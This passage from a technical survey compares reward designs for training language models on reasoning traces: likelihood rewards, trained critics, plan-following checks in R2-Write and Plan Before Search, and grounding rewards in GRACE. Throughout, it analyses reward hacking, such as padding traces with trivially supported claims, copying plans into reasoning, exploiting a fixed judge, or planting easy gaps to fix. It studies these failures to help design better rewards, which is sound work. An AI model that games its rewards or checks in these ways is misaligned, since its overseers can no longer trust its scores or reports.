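Some of the benefit may also come from the style of thinking. The prompts told the generator to use phrases such as "hmm" and "wait, that's a bit...". When the team removed those instructions, the score in the literature and arts field of WritingBench fell from 70.6 to 62.0, while the other five fields lost less than four points each. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the phrases make reasoning more flexible. They could be right, since a writer who says "wait" may go on to reconsider a dull plot.

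### Rewarding the trace directly

The same test can serve as a reward, with no search and no imitation of traces. In *Native Reasoning Models*, a different group, also Wang and colleagues, have the student write its own traces without seeing the reference answer $y^\star$. For each trace they compute the probability of every token of the reference,

$$c_i = \pi_\theta(y^\star_i \mid x, z, y^\star_{<i}),$$

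and combine these into a single number $R(z) = f(c_1, \dots, c_T)$. The reward is the gain over an empty trace, with losses counted as zero:

$$R'(z) = \max\big(0,\; R(z) - R(\varnothing)\big).$$

The method then compares rewards within a group of traces, as in GRPO, so the model doesn't learn which trace to prefer from a group in which no trace does better than an empty one.

A lot depends on the choice of $f$. An earlier method, RLPR, takes the ordinary average of the probabilities. The paper also tries their geometric mean, which is exactly one divided by the perplexity, and weighted sums that count a token more heavily if the model found it hard without a trace. In one version the weight is $w_i = -\log c_i^{\text{base}}$, where $c_i^{\text{base}}$ is the token's probability after an empty trace. With the probabilities assumed above for "new cot by express", the rewards are:

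| Trace | First three words | "express" | Average | Geometric mean | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves to be polite | 0.98 each | 0.06 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons from the due date | 0.88 each | 0.30 | 0.035 | 0.153 | 0.454 |

The average favours the trace that only makes easy-to-predict words slightly easier to predict. Most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so a model can earn this reward with traces that have no useful content. This fits the experiments, in which RLPR's traces quickly became short and repetitive, and a model judge rated them poorly. The traces trained with the other formulas stayed long and varied.

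The method adds a small supervised loss on only the two thinking tags, and the software appends the closing tag if a trace hits the length limit without one. Unlike a format penalty, the method can restore a lost format even when none of the model's samples has it.

Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 question-answer pairs without traces, and compared this training with SFT on the same pairs. Llama-3.1-8B's overall score on nine benchmarks was 46.0 after SFT and 56.2 with the weighted-sum reward, though the nine individual scores in the paper average 43.3 and 54.5, a slightly larger gap. The gain was greatest on GSM8K, where accuracy was 29% after SFT and 76% with the reward. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about its output, the scores were 58.3 after SFT and 59.0 with the reward.

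The baseline is SFT on answers alone, so these results don't show how the method compares with SFT on generated traces. The method also still imitates the answers, because each update both reinforces the useful traces and makes the reference answer more probable after them. Much of the training data had no checkable answer, but the benchmarks did not include creative writing, dialogue or counselling.

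### Plans for the next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used a likelihood reward on a task that really is open-ended. Their model reads a condensed account of a novel so far, with character sheets, the latest chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the same model then writes the chapter from the plan. The reward depends on how far the plan $a$ lowers that frozen model's perplexity on the chapter the novelist wrote:

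$$I = \left[1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right] \times 100.$$

The reward is 0 if the improvement is below 0.05%, 0.5 if it is between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 if it is between 1% and 2%, and 1 if it is higher. These percentages apply to every token, so a 2% improvement makes a 2,000-token chapter about $10^{17}$ times more probable. Before training, the seven-billion-parameter model's plans slightly raised perplexity on average.

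The data came from 30 novels published in 2024 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have memorized them. The four test novels were not in the training set. Gurung and Lapata asked people who work in creative writing to compare chapters in pairs, with 20 comparisons for each pair of methods. The estimated probability that a reader prefers the chapter written from the trained model's plan was 90% against a model trained with SFT on the chapters, 76.5% against the untrained model without a plan, and 64.7% against the untrained model with its own plan. With 20 comparisons, the last figure could easily be due to chance.

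The SFT model was also a weak baseline. It had overfitted to about a thousand chapters and repeated itself so badly that readers preferred even the untrained model. In initial tests, readers almost always preferred the novelist's own chapter to any model's. Still, the reward has some connection to quality. Over 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a modest but statistically significant correlation of 0.33 with readers' choices.

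A plan can raise the probability of a chapter without being about that chapter. When Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, used the same reward, the model drifted into generic advice, such as that the chapter is interesting. They changed the reward to

$$R = I(x, y, a) - \gamma\, I(x, y^{r}, a),$$

where $y^{r}$ is a random chapter from another book and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the shop, a plan to be warm and helpful might improve the prediction of the cot reply by 1.0% and of a reply about a broken lamp by 0.9%. A plan to offer express delivery before the 14th might improve them by 1.5% and 0.1%. With $\gamma = 1$, the generic plan's reward shrinks to 0.1 while the specific plan keeps 1.4. In the experiment, the ratio of distinct words to all words in the plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136.

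A likelihood reward doesn't require readable reasoning, either. That paper mainly presents a method for replacing some of the reasoning with vectors that don't stand for particular words. The vectors and remaining text together averaged 193 tokens, compared with 721 for ordinary reasoning, and kept about 69% of the gain in the reward. The shop couldn't compare a reply with reasons stored in such vectors.

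### Training against a critic

Likelihood is always computed for one particular text, while a critic can compare two different answers and prefer either. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method that trains a single model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it reads the question, an expert's answer and the policy's answer in one prompt, and decides which is the expert's or declares a tie.

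The critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and a smaller reward, $\tau_{\text{crit}}$, for declaring a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ if the critic declares a tie. The best setting on mathematics used $\tau_{\text{crit}} = 0.55$ and $\tau_{\text{pol}} = 0.6$. With these values, a critic that is 52% sure which answer is the expert's gets more reward by declaring a tie, because guessing would earn only 0.52 on average. Without ties, a policy that had caught up with the expert would receive essentially random rewards.

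The critic keeps learning during training, so the policy can't use the same trick for long. The researchers also train the critic on answers from earlier in training, so that it can still recognize tricks the policy has stopped using. When they removed this step, a small model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

*Escaping the Verifier* compares the critic with SFT on generated traces and with a likelihood reward. To generate the traces, the untrained model read each expert answer and wrote a rationale for it, much as REER's generator does in its first step, but without a search. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 scored each poem out of 100 and compared it with the expert's poem.

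| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Poem score | Wins against the expert's poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| SFT on answers | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| SFT on generated traces and answers | 48.6% | 57.7 | 5.1% |
| Likelihood reward | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| Critic (RARO) | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| RLVR | 66.2% | – | – |

Adding generated traces to SFT improved the mathematics results but lowered the poem score by almost eight points, and the two smaller models lost even more on poetry. A trace written to explain a known answer can evidently be worse than no trace. DeepWriter's traces may well have been better, since they came from a much larger model and went through a search, but its ablations include no model trained on the finished texts without traces. The poetry results make that missing comparison more important.

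The likelihood reward helped with mathematics but barely changed the poem score, which seems to conflict with the results on novels. One likely reason is that the synopsis of the next chapter gives the planner a rough outline of what will happen, so a good plan can make the real chapter noticeably more probable. Thousands of good poems could satisfy a request for a poem, and no amount of planning can identify the one the expert wrote.

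#### Models that imitate a particular person

A critic can also be a fixed judge. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write a particular user's next message. The shop might use such a model to play customers to test its replies. The person who wrote about the cot could have asked for a refund, sent a tracking number or simply complained, so her actual next message is one of many plausible ones.

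The judge, a much larger model, reads the user's earlier messages and two candidate responses, one of them real. Its score $s$ runs from 1, if it is confident that the real response is the human one, to 7, if it is confident that the model's is. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

The cap at 5 guards against reward hacking. In early experiments, models learned to write responses that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. The team also penalized responses that were much longer or shorter than the real one.

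All the trained versions started from SFT on traces written by Qwen3-8B, which read each real response and described what might have led the user to write it. The researchers then continued training with one of three rewards: the judge's score, similarity to the real response, or the probability of the real response. The probability reward did worse than the other two in automatic evaluations, so they left it out of the test with human participants. The table shows how often participants picked the model's response as the human one. Each figure is based on 600 judgements.

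| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on generated traces | 49% | 41% |
| Plus similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Plus Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward improved on SFT in both settings, but it beat the similarity reward only in chat. SFT on generated traces had already reached chance level in chat, so imitation was not failing there. Participants took the model for the human 57% of the time, more often than they chose the actual human, which the cap was meant to discourage. A score of 4 means the judge can't tell the two apart, so a cap at 5 still gives the model a small reward for scoring above that point.

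### Leaked wording and other good answers

Quoting a text is the easiest way to make it more probable. If the trace contains the full staff reply, the model can copy it and the perplexity falls almost to 1, although the trace explains nothing. This is a danger for REER because the finished text is in the generator's context whenever it writes or revises a segment. The generator's prompt includes two promises, in capitals, not to copy the solution. Another prompt specifies that a draft inside the trace should be neither too vague nor a direct copy. The search also leaves the finished text out of the instructions when it computes perplexity, so any improvement has to come from the trace. These measures don't prevent a partial leak, and a revision that borrows a distinctive name or phrase from the finished text will tend to score better than one that doesn't. The filters for repetition and unfinished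 thinking wouldn't catch it.

Leaks of facts could do more harm than leaks of style. Suppose the staff member looked up the parcel and told the customer that it was in a depot in Leeds. A trace that mentions Leeds makes that reply much more probable, but nothing in the customer's message points to Leeds. A student trained on many such traces would learn to invent depots. Fiction writers are supposed to invent places, which may be why this doesn't hurt DeepWriter's results.

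Native Reasoning Models and the story planner are safer here because the model writes its trace before it is given the reference. It can only guess the wording, unless it memorized the text in earlier training. Gurung and Lapata guard against memorization by using recent novels. Their penalty for helping with other books' chapters only works against plans that are too general, and wouldn't catch a leaked sentence, which helps only with its own chapter.

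Seeing the reference late does not help answers that differ from it. A plan to let the customer collect a cot from a nearby branch today may be better than express delivery, but it makes "by express" less probable, so the reward falls. The weighted sum could make this worse on open-ended tasks. A token that is hard for the model to predict often carries the next step in a mathematics solution, but in a letter it may just as well be part of an unusual way of saying goodbye. Training over many replies should average out some of these chance effects. Gurung and Lapata's reward also limits them, because a plan gains nothing more once it has improved the prediction by 2%.

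A critic handles this better because it can pick the collection offer over the express delivery, or call a tie, even though the two replies share few words. The results for poems and chat users suggest that this matters most where many answers are good. But a critic rewards answers that pass for an expert's, so it also rewards copying the expert's habits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also warn that a simulator may learn to exploit their fixed judge's blind spots.

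The critics in both systems receive only the answers, so their rewards, like any outcome reward, can reinforce a plan that has nothing to do with the reply. A likelihood reward gives some protection because it compares the model's predictions of the same text with and without the trace, and rewards the trace only if it changes them. Ruling out unrelated plans requires a check on the trace itself, such as R2-Write's, in which a judge compares the text with its plan.

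## R2-Write and rewards for carrying out a stated plan

R2-Write trains a writing model to find faults in its own draft, plan changes, and make them in the final text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*R²-Write*, 2026) first measured how much reasoning helps existing models write. Turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME competition from 20.9% to 67.3%, but raised its WritingBench score only from 71.2 to 71.8.

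The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the steps in several models' traces by type. In mathematics, checking results and backtracking from mistakes helped the models reach correct answers. In writing, the models mostly set goals for parts of the text and rarely checked anything. Liu and colleagues concluded that this lack of checking holds models back in writing. A model can check whether a text repeats itself, skips an instruction or contradicts its sources, although they accept that no check can settle whether a story is beautiful.

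### Traces built from a judge's criticism

To make training data, a writer model drafts an answer, and a judge model scores it against criteria for that prompt and lists its faults. The writer rephrases this criticism as its own reflection, using phrases such as "Wait, I notice that", and states what it will change. It then revises the draft, and the judge scores the new version. The pipeline keeps a revision only if the score rises and allows at most three rounds.

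If the judge objected that a draft reply to the cot message left out the parcel's location, the trace would read as though the writer had noticed the omission unprompted. The finished trace contains the writer's first thoughts, first draft and successful reflections. The last revision becomes the answer.

The first stage of training is SFT on 3,000 of these teacher traces. The traces are unfaithful by construction, because a judge found the faults that the writer in the trace appears to find. The student has no judge after training, so it has to find faults itself, and it could easily learn to write "wait" without learning what to look for. The second stage, reinforcement learning on another 5,000 prompts, therefore rewards the student for reflections in which it finds something worth fixing.

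### Rewarding revisions that reach the final text

The second stage uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. A model judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, supplies both parts of the reward. For the answer reward $R_a$, the judge compares the final text with a strong reference text. The model being trained gets 1 if its text is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse.

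For the process reward $R_p$, the judge picks out every passage in the trace where the model finds a fault, and applies three tests:

- The fault is real and worth fixing.
- The proposed change is specific and fits the criteria for the prompt.
- The final text makes the change.

A passage scores +1 if it passes all three and −1 otherwise, and $R_p$ is the average over all such passages. Only the test of the final text is a plan-following check. The other two judge the plan itself. The total reward is

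$$R = \begin{cases} \alpha R_a + (1-\alpha) R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0, \\ R_a & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.25$, so the process reward has three times the weight of the answer reward. This gives the following totals:

| Final text compared with the reference | All revisions pass | Half pass | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Equal | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
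| Worse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The process reward counts only when $R_a$ is positive because a model could otherwise earn it with a bad text. Suppose the model writes a rambling reply to the cot message, notices that the apology is missing, and adds one. Without the condition, this reply would earn 0.75 even though it lost to the reference. A reply that beat the reference with half its revisions passing would earn only 0.25. Liu and colleagues give this reason for the condition but did not test training without it.

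In the right-hand column of the table, a text that beats the reference earns −0.5 if none of its revisions pass, which is less than a losing text earns. More than a third of the revisions have to pass before a winning text scores above a losing one. A process reward that ran from 0 to 1 would avoid this. The flaw doesn't seem to have disrupted training, since the answer and process rewards rose together, but it could matter for a model that writes well but revises badly.

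The condition also leaves a weak model without guidance, because if all its texts lose to the reference, they all get a reward of 0, however good the revisions. *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite condition. It trains models to answer factual questions by searching, and gives a bonus for format and plan-following only when the answer scores zero. The bonus therefore guides a model whose answers are all wrong, without affecting the reward for partly right answers. However, an answer that overlaps slightly with the correct one can get a lower reward than a completely wrong answer that is well formatted and follows its plan. Capping the bonus at 0.2 limits this problem.

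Multiplication is a smoother alternative. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AURAL*, train models that reply to speech, and they reward short reasoning. Apart from small penalties for outputs that don't end properly, their reward is

$$R = q\,\big[1 + 0.5\,(1 - \ell)\big],$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer from 0 to 1, and $\ell$ runs from 0 for the shortest reasoning to 1 for the longest. A perfect answer earns between 1 and 1.5, an answer of half the quality earns between 0.5 and 0.75, and a worthless one earns nothing. Their bonus is for brevity, but a developer could put a plan-following score in the same place.

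### How much the rewards added to SFT

The table shows results for versions of Qwen3-8B. The research column gives the percentage of key points that each version's reports covered, and the translation column gives accuracy on long Chinese and English texts.

| Training | WritingBench | Research | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 63.8 | 18.8 |
| Answer reward only | 78.4 | 68.8 | 19.3 |
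| SFT on R2-Write answers, no traces | 76.7 | 65.7 | 20.1 |
| SFT on ordinary teacher traces | 78.8 | 66.4 | 21.7 |
| The same, plus answer reward | 80.2 | 68.9 | 20.4 |
| SFT on R2-Write traces | 80.7 | 70.1 | 22.7 |
| The same, plus answer reward | 82.2 | 71.6 | 23.2 |
| The same, plus answer and process rewards | 83.8 | 72.5 | 23.5 |

R2-Write is the main example of a plan-following reward, but most of its improvement on WritingBench came from copying traces. The full method scored 12 points higher than the starting model. SFT on the traces contributed almost nine of those points, the answer reward added 1.5, and the process reward added another 1.6. SFT on these traces also did better than reinforcement learning without SFT.

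These results also include two comparisons that the DeepWriter experiments lacked. A model trained on the same final answers without the traces scored four points lower on WritingBench, so the traces helped. One trained on ordinary traces from a larger Qwen model scored about two points lower, so traces with revisions seem to be better training data. Part of that gap may come from better answers, though, because the R2-Write answers had been through several rounds of criticism. DeepWriter scored 73.1 in this comparison.

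The benefit of the process reward is less certain. The differences are small, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error. Fluency in translation fell slightly, from 10.91 to 10.82. Model judges scored the texts, and no human readers compared them. But the process reward made the traces about 20% shorter than those from training with the answer reward alone, and the texts did not get worse.

R2-Write also scores the traces on the three tests used in the reward. On WritingBench prompts, the score rose from 0.586 after SFT to 0.660 with the answer reward and 0.805 with both rewards. The last figure mainly shows that the model learned to do what it was rewarded for. The rise to 0.660 is more informative because that training did not directly reward revisions. Models that learn to write better texts apparently also get somewhat better at making useful revisions and carrying them out.

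### Scoring by shared words and key points

Running a model judge on every sample is expensive, and cheaper programs can test whether a model follows its plan. In *Plan Before Search*, the model first splits a question into sub-questions. For each one it writes a block of thinking, runs a search and summarizes what it found. The plan reward compares each sub-question $p$ with the thinking $t$ for that step by counting the words they share:

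$$\text{F1}(p, t) = \frac{2 \times \text{number of shared words}}{\text{words in } p + \text{words in } t}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, the question is who designed the ship used by the leader of the first team to cross the interior of Greenland. The second sub-question in the plan is "Determine the name of the ship used by this team leader", which has 11 words. By that point the model has identified the leader as Fridtjof Nansen. The table scores three possible thoughts, each 14 words long. The model generated the middle one, and the other two are invented for comparison.

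| Thinking at this step | Shared words | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nansen led the crossing, so I need to know which vessel he sailed in | 1 | 0.08 |
| Next, I need to determine the name of the ship used by Fridtjof Nansen | 8 | 0.64 |
| Next I will determine the name of the ship used by this team leader | 11 | 0.88 |

The first thought follows the plan and uses what the model has learned, but it shares only the word "the" with the sub-question. The last thought gets the highest score, although it only repeats the plan.

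Qian and colleagues limit this problem with a threshold. An average overlap above 0.25 gets the full reward of 1, so the model gains nothing from copying more words. Without the threshold, training collapsed around step 90, when the model began to copy its plan word for word into its thinking. The threshold doesn't help the paraphrase in the table. If every step had the same overlap as that one, the reward would still be only 0.08. The reward was still useful as a rough signal. Removing it lowered average accuracy on questions that need several searches from 37.0% to 35.3% for one model and from 36.9% to 34.4% for another.

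Qian and colleagues also compared traces from different teachers. Most of the models could not learn to plan through reinforcement learning alone and needed SFT first. SFT on traces from a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to plan through reinforcement learning led to accuracy 1.4 points higher on average than SFT on correct traces from a 72-billion-parameter model. After SFT on the larger model's traces, reinforcement learning also collapsed repeatedly for two of the three models tested. Qian and colleagues think that small models can't reliably reproduce the larger model's style. If so, a developer who copies traces should choose a teacher whose style the student can reproduce, even if a stronger teacher is available.

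A score based on meaning deals with paraphrase better. Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026), in *DecomposeR*, train a model to write long research reports. Its planner lays out searches and branches of the report, and lists the key points each branch should cover. The same underlying model then writes the branches with a different set of added weights. A program compares the sentences of each branch with its key points using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings. It also counts how many of each key point's words appear in the branch. Together these give each branch a score $r_v$ between 0 and 1, and the reward for $n$ branches is

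$$R_{\text{exec}} = \frac{n}{\sum_{v} \frac{1}{1 + r_v}} - 1.$$

If one of two branches covers everything and the other nothing, the ordinary average is 0.5, but this formula gives 0.33. A model therefore can't easily make up for neglecting one branch by covering the other thoroughly.

Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that matching by embeddings can give too much credit to text that is similar but incomplete. Counting words doesn't solve this. Suppose a key point for the cot reply is "express delivery arrives before the 14th". The sentence "we cannot promise that express delivery arrives before the 14th" contains all of those words but means nearly the opposite.

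Reinforcement learning raised the system's average score on three benchmarks from 46.4 to 51.7. The training used many rewards at once, so the gain doesn't isolate the value of the key points. Hussain and colleagues did show that the plans improved. When GPT-4.1 wrote the reports, the planner's plans scored 39.8 on one benchmark after reinforcement learning, versus 35.4 after SFT alone.

### Plans that are easy to follow

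A model can pass a plan-following check by changing its answer to fit the plan, or by writing a plan that its answer will fit anyway. The simplest such plan is the answer itself. For example, if the trace for the cot message contains the whole reply under the heading "plan", the reply will follow that plan perfectly.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, designed a reward to address this problem. They train models to answer mathematics problems by writing a preplan, then a numbered plan, then the solution. The preplan describes the type of problem, the useful tools and the likely pitfalls, without solving anything. A judge model, whose weights stay fixed during training, rates from 1 to 5 how well the plan follows the preplan. Its instructions are to give even a good plan a low score if the plan ignores the preplan, and to reserve a 5 for plans that would have been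 different under a different preplan.

Wang and Zhang point out that a model can satisfy this judge by writing the derivation itself as the preplan, because the plan then matches it trivially. They therefore add a style penalty. A simple program looks for six signs that a preplan is solving the problem:

- phrases such as "simplifies to"
- phrases such as "the answer"
- three or more equals signs
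- numbers with three or more digits
- two or more long formulas
- four or more formulas of any length

The first two signs carry no penalty, and each additional one carries a 0.1 penalty. The adherence reward is at most 0.1, so a third sign cancels it.

This is a sensible precaution, but Wang and Zhang give the loophole as a reason for their design without measuring how often models use it, and their ablation reports only accuracy. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B got 14 right with rewards for outcome and format alone, 16 with the style penalty added, and 19 with the full method. (Another version, with the adherence reward, got 18 right, but it is unclear whether it included the penalty.) The signs are also specific to mathematics and easy to avoid, since a model can describe a derivation in words. A shop would need its own rule, such as a limit on how many phrases the plan and the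 reply can share.

The opposite trick is to write a vague plan, such as "Reply warmly and address her concerns", which almost any reply to the cot message would satisfy. A style penalty won't catch this because the plan's wording shows no sign of the problem. R2-Write partly guards against it, since its judge fails a revision that doesn't describe a specific change.

Another experiment by Wang and Zhang shows how little accuracy a model can lose when its plan is vague. They replaced their trained models' preplans and let the models continue from there. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by majority vote over 16 attempts.

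| Preplan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2% | 84.8% | 65.8% |
| The model's own, sentences reordered | 96.4% | 82.6% | 57.8% |
| A generic text with no content | 94.2% | 80.2% | 59.4% |
| From a different problem | 46.8% | 27.8% | 37.0% |

The models do use the preplan, because the wrong one ruins their answers. Wang and Zhang credit the adherence reward for this, but they didn't repeat the test on models trained without it. The generic text lowered these models' scores by only three to six points. A model could therefore drift towards vague preplans and lose little accuracy, while the adherence judge would have less and less to check. The bottom row also suggests a risk in rewarding models for following a plan, since a better problem-solver would notice that the preplan belonged to another problem and ignore it.

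A model could exploit R2-Write's reward more subtly by leaving an obvious gap in its first draft, then noticing and filling it. Such a revision would probably pass all three tests. Because the process reward is an average, easy revisions also dilute failures. One failed revision alone gives −1, but one failure and three easy successes give +0.5. Liu and colleagues report no sign of this, and the shorter traces are evidence against it, since padding them with easy revisions would probably make them longer.

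DecomposeR avoids the problem by separating planning from writing. It rewards the planner for covering what a good report should contain, not for making the plan easy to carry out. It then generates the plans before training the weights that write the report, so training those weights can't make the plans easier. A model that writes its plan and reply in one output lacks this separation, so it needs some other test of the plan and a judge that can recognise when the reply departs from it.

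### Testing a judge with mismatched pairs

A judge that approves almost everything will rate almost every plan as carried out. One way to test for this is to pair plans with replies written for other plans. If the judge approves those pairs too, its approval of the real pairs is little evidence that the replies followed their plans.

The training data for *AURAL* would suit such a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash listened to recordings of spoken conversations and wrote a trace for each one. Each trace describes what is audible, what the speaker needs, any risk, and a plan for the reply. If the speaker's voice is shaky, with long pauses, the plan might be to reassure them before giving advice. A developer could pair that plan with the reply to a different speaker and ask the judge whether the reply carries it out.

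If the judge approved most of the true pairs and few of the mismatched ones, that would suggest it was comparing the plans with the replies. But even a careful judge would approve many mismatched pairs if the plans were vague, because a vague plan fits other replies as well as it fits its own. Gurung and colleagues used the same idea in a reward that penalized story plans if they helped to predict a chapter from a different book.

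Mismatched pairs can be too easy to spot, however. A judge can tell from the topic alone that a plan about a cot doesn't belong with a reply about a broken lamp. During training, it has to notice when a reply to the right customer leaves out one thing in the plan. A harder control would pair the cot plan with a reply to another customer whose parcel is late, or keep the real reply and change "express replacement" to "refund" in the plan. Liu and colleagues asked three experts to review model judges' scores on 100 cases, and the experts agreed with about 90% of them. But those scores measured the quality of the texts, so the agreement doesn't show how well the judge can tell whether a model carried out its revisions.

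## GRACE and rewards for reasoning supported by evidence

A reply can follow its plan exactly even when the plan relies on something the customer never wrote, such as the two phone calls in the earlier example. Catching this error requires a grounding check, which compares the claims in the trace with the model's source material.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) provides a benchmark and a training set for grounding checks, and uses the check as a reward. A step of a trace is labelled as grounded if the source material supports every claim in it, directly or by valid deduction. A true statement from the model's general knowledge counts as ungrounded.

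### Labelling each step

Ten models wrote traces for questions from four data sets. Two of the sets require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two contain logic exam questions about short texts. Pham and colleagues removed more than half of the logic questions because nobody could answer them from the text alone. That restriction would be a problem for the shop, because understanding "She needs a cot before the 14th" depends on knowing what a newborn sleeps in, which the customer doesn't explain.

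To find out how steps go wrong, the team had a model criticise traces freely, grouped more than 30,000 criticisms by similarity, and merged the groups into eight categories. On the Wikipedia questions, a step may invent a fact, contradict a passage, attach a fact to the wrong person or thing, or claim that information is missing when it is there. On the logic questions, it may reverse a condition, misread the argument, break a stated rule, or conclude more than the text supports. In one example of this last error, the text refers to "almost all" advances in genetic research, but the step refers to every advance. Leaving the categories out of the judge's prompt lowered Gemma-4-31B's F1 score for labelling steps from 77.5 to 68.8.

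Three judge models labelled 160,000 traces. The training set contains 6,915 of these, on which at least two judges agreed about every step. The test set contains 437 traces on which the judges disagreed, and people labelled those.

Of the test traces with at least one ungrounded step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In one, the question was which airport serves the city where a footballer's team is based. The model wrote that the club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly named Stockholm's Arlanda airport. The fact about Bromma is true but appears in none of the passages. An outcome reward would reinforce this trace all the same. (The team chose these traces for being hard to judge, so the rate may be different for ordinary ones.)

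### Adding grounding to the answer reward

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the training set to label steps as grounded or not. They then used it in GRPO with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + \text{F1} + \frac{\text{grounded steps}}{\text{all steps}}.$$

The format term is 0 if the output has at least one numbered step and a final answer, and −1 otherwise. F1 again measures word overlap, here between the model's answer and the correct one. The table shows the average answer F1 and the percentage of steps that a larger judge, Qwen3.5-27B, labeled as grounded.

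| Model | Training | Logic F1 | Wikipedia F1 | Grounded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 |
| | GRPO, answer reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| | GRPO, answer and grounding rewards | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 |
| | GRPO, answer reward | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| | GRPO, answer and grounding rewards | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 |

For the smaller model, the answer reward alone more than doubled F1 on the Wikipedia questions but made the reasoning less grounded. The grounding reward reversed that loss and slightly improved the answers. For the larger model, the answer reward did not make the reasoning less grounded, and the grounding reward added only one point. The gain may be small because the labeller is also a 4B model and misses the kind of error that a model of its own size makes.

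Qwen3.5-27B measured grounding in the evaluation and was also one of the three judges that labelled the training set. Errors it tends to miss could therefore go unpenalized in training and undetected in the evaluation. Nobody checked the trained models' traces by hand.

Pham and colleagues compare their trained models with untrained ones, but not with models fine-tuned on grounded traces. They had the data for that comparison, since about half of their training set consists of fully grounded traces. Without it, the experiment supports adding a grounding reward to an answer reward, but gives no evidence that either works better than imitation.

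### Raising the score without better reasoning

Suppose the trace for the cot message has five steps:

1. She ordered a cot three weeks ago.
2. The tracking page has not changed since Monday.
3. The courier has lost the parcel.
4. She has phoned twice.
5. Her baby is due on the 14th.

The message supports three of the five claims, so the grounding score is 0.6. The model then adds five more claims, that the customer is writing about an order, that the order was for a cot, that she mentions a tracking page, that she mentions a baby, and that she has asked a question. The message supports all of these, so 8 of the 10 claims are now supported and the score rises to 0.8. The reasoning is no better, because it still includes the unsupported claims about the lost parcel and the phone calls.

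If the other samples in the group have equally good answers but score 0.6 for grounding, GRPO will strongly reinforce the padded one.

The model also determines where each step ends. If it puts the lost parcel and the phone calls into a single step, only one step in four is ungrounded and the score is 0.75. If it writes only that she ordered a cot, the score is 1. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the steps to a reward for the correct answer, so it has the same weakness. The answer reward limits these tricks only if they make the answer worse, and restating the question probably doesn't. Pham and colleagues don't report whether their trained models wrote more steps, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point gain over the answer reward alone could come from padding.

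### Claims that a program can check

Padding works because the model chooses which claims to make. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the list of claims in advance and uses a check that needs no model judge.

They train models to find the best move in a chess position. The first stage is SFT on 10,000 synthetic traces, which a program built from analysis by Stockfish, a strong chess engine. Every trace follows the same schema. For each of three candidate moves, it lists any capture, check or forced mate, the likely continuation, the advantage in pawns and the probability of winning. It ends with the chosen move. The wording is so regular that a program can find each claim by matching patterns in the text.

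The second stage is GRPO. The reward depends partly on the quality of the chosen move and partly on the accuracy of the claims. The program checks a claimed capture against the rules of chess and a claimed win rate against Stockfish's. A win rate within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's gets a score of 1, and the score falls steadily to zero at 10 points away. If Stockfish gives 87% and the trace gives 82%, the claim scores about 0.5. A missing claim scores zero, so leaving out hard claims doesn't help. During training, the reward gives more weight to the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong.

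Another part of the reward checks whether the model chose the move it had given the highest win rate, which is a simple test of plan-following. The last column of the table shows how often it did.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in win rate | Choice fits own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| | SFT, then move reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
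| | SFT, then move and claim rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| | SFT, then move reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| | SFT, then move and claim rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

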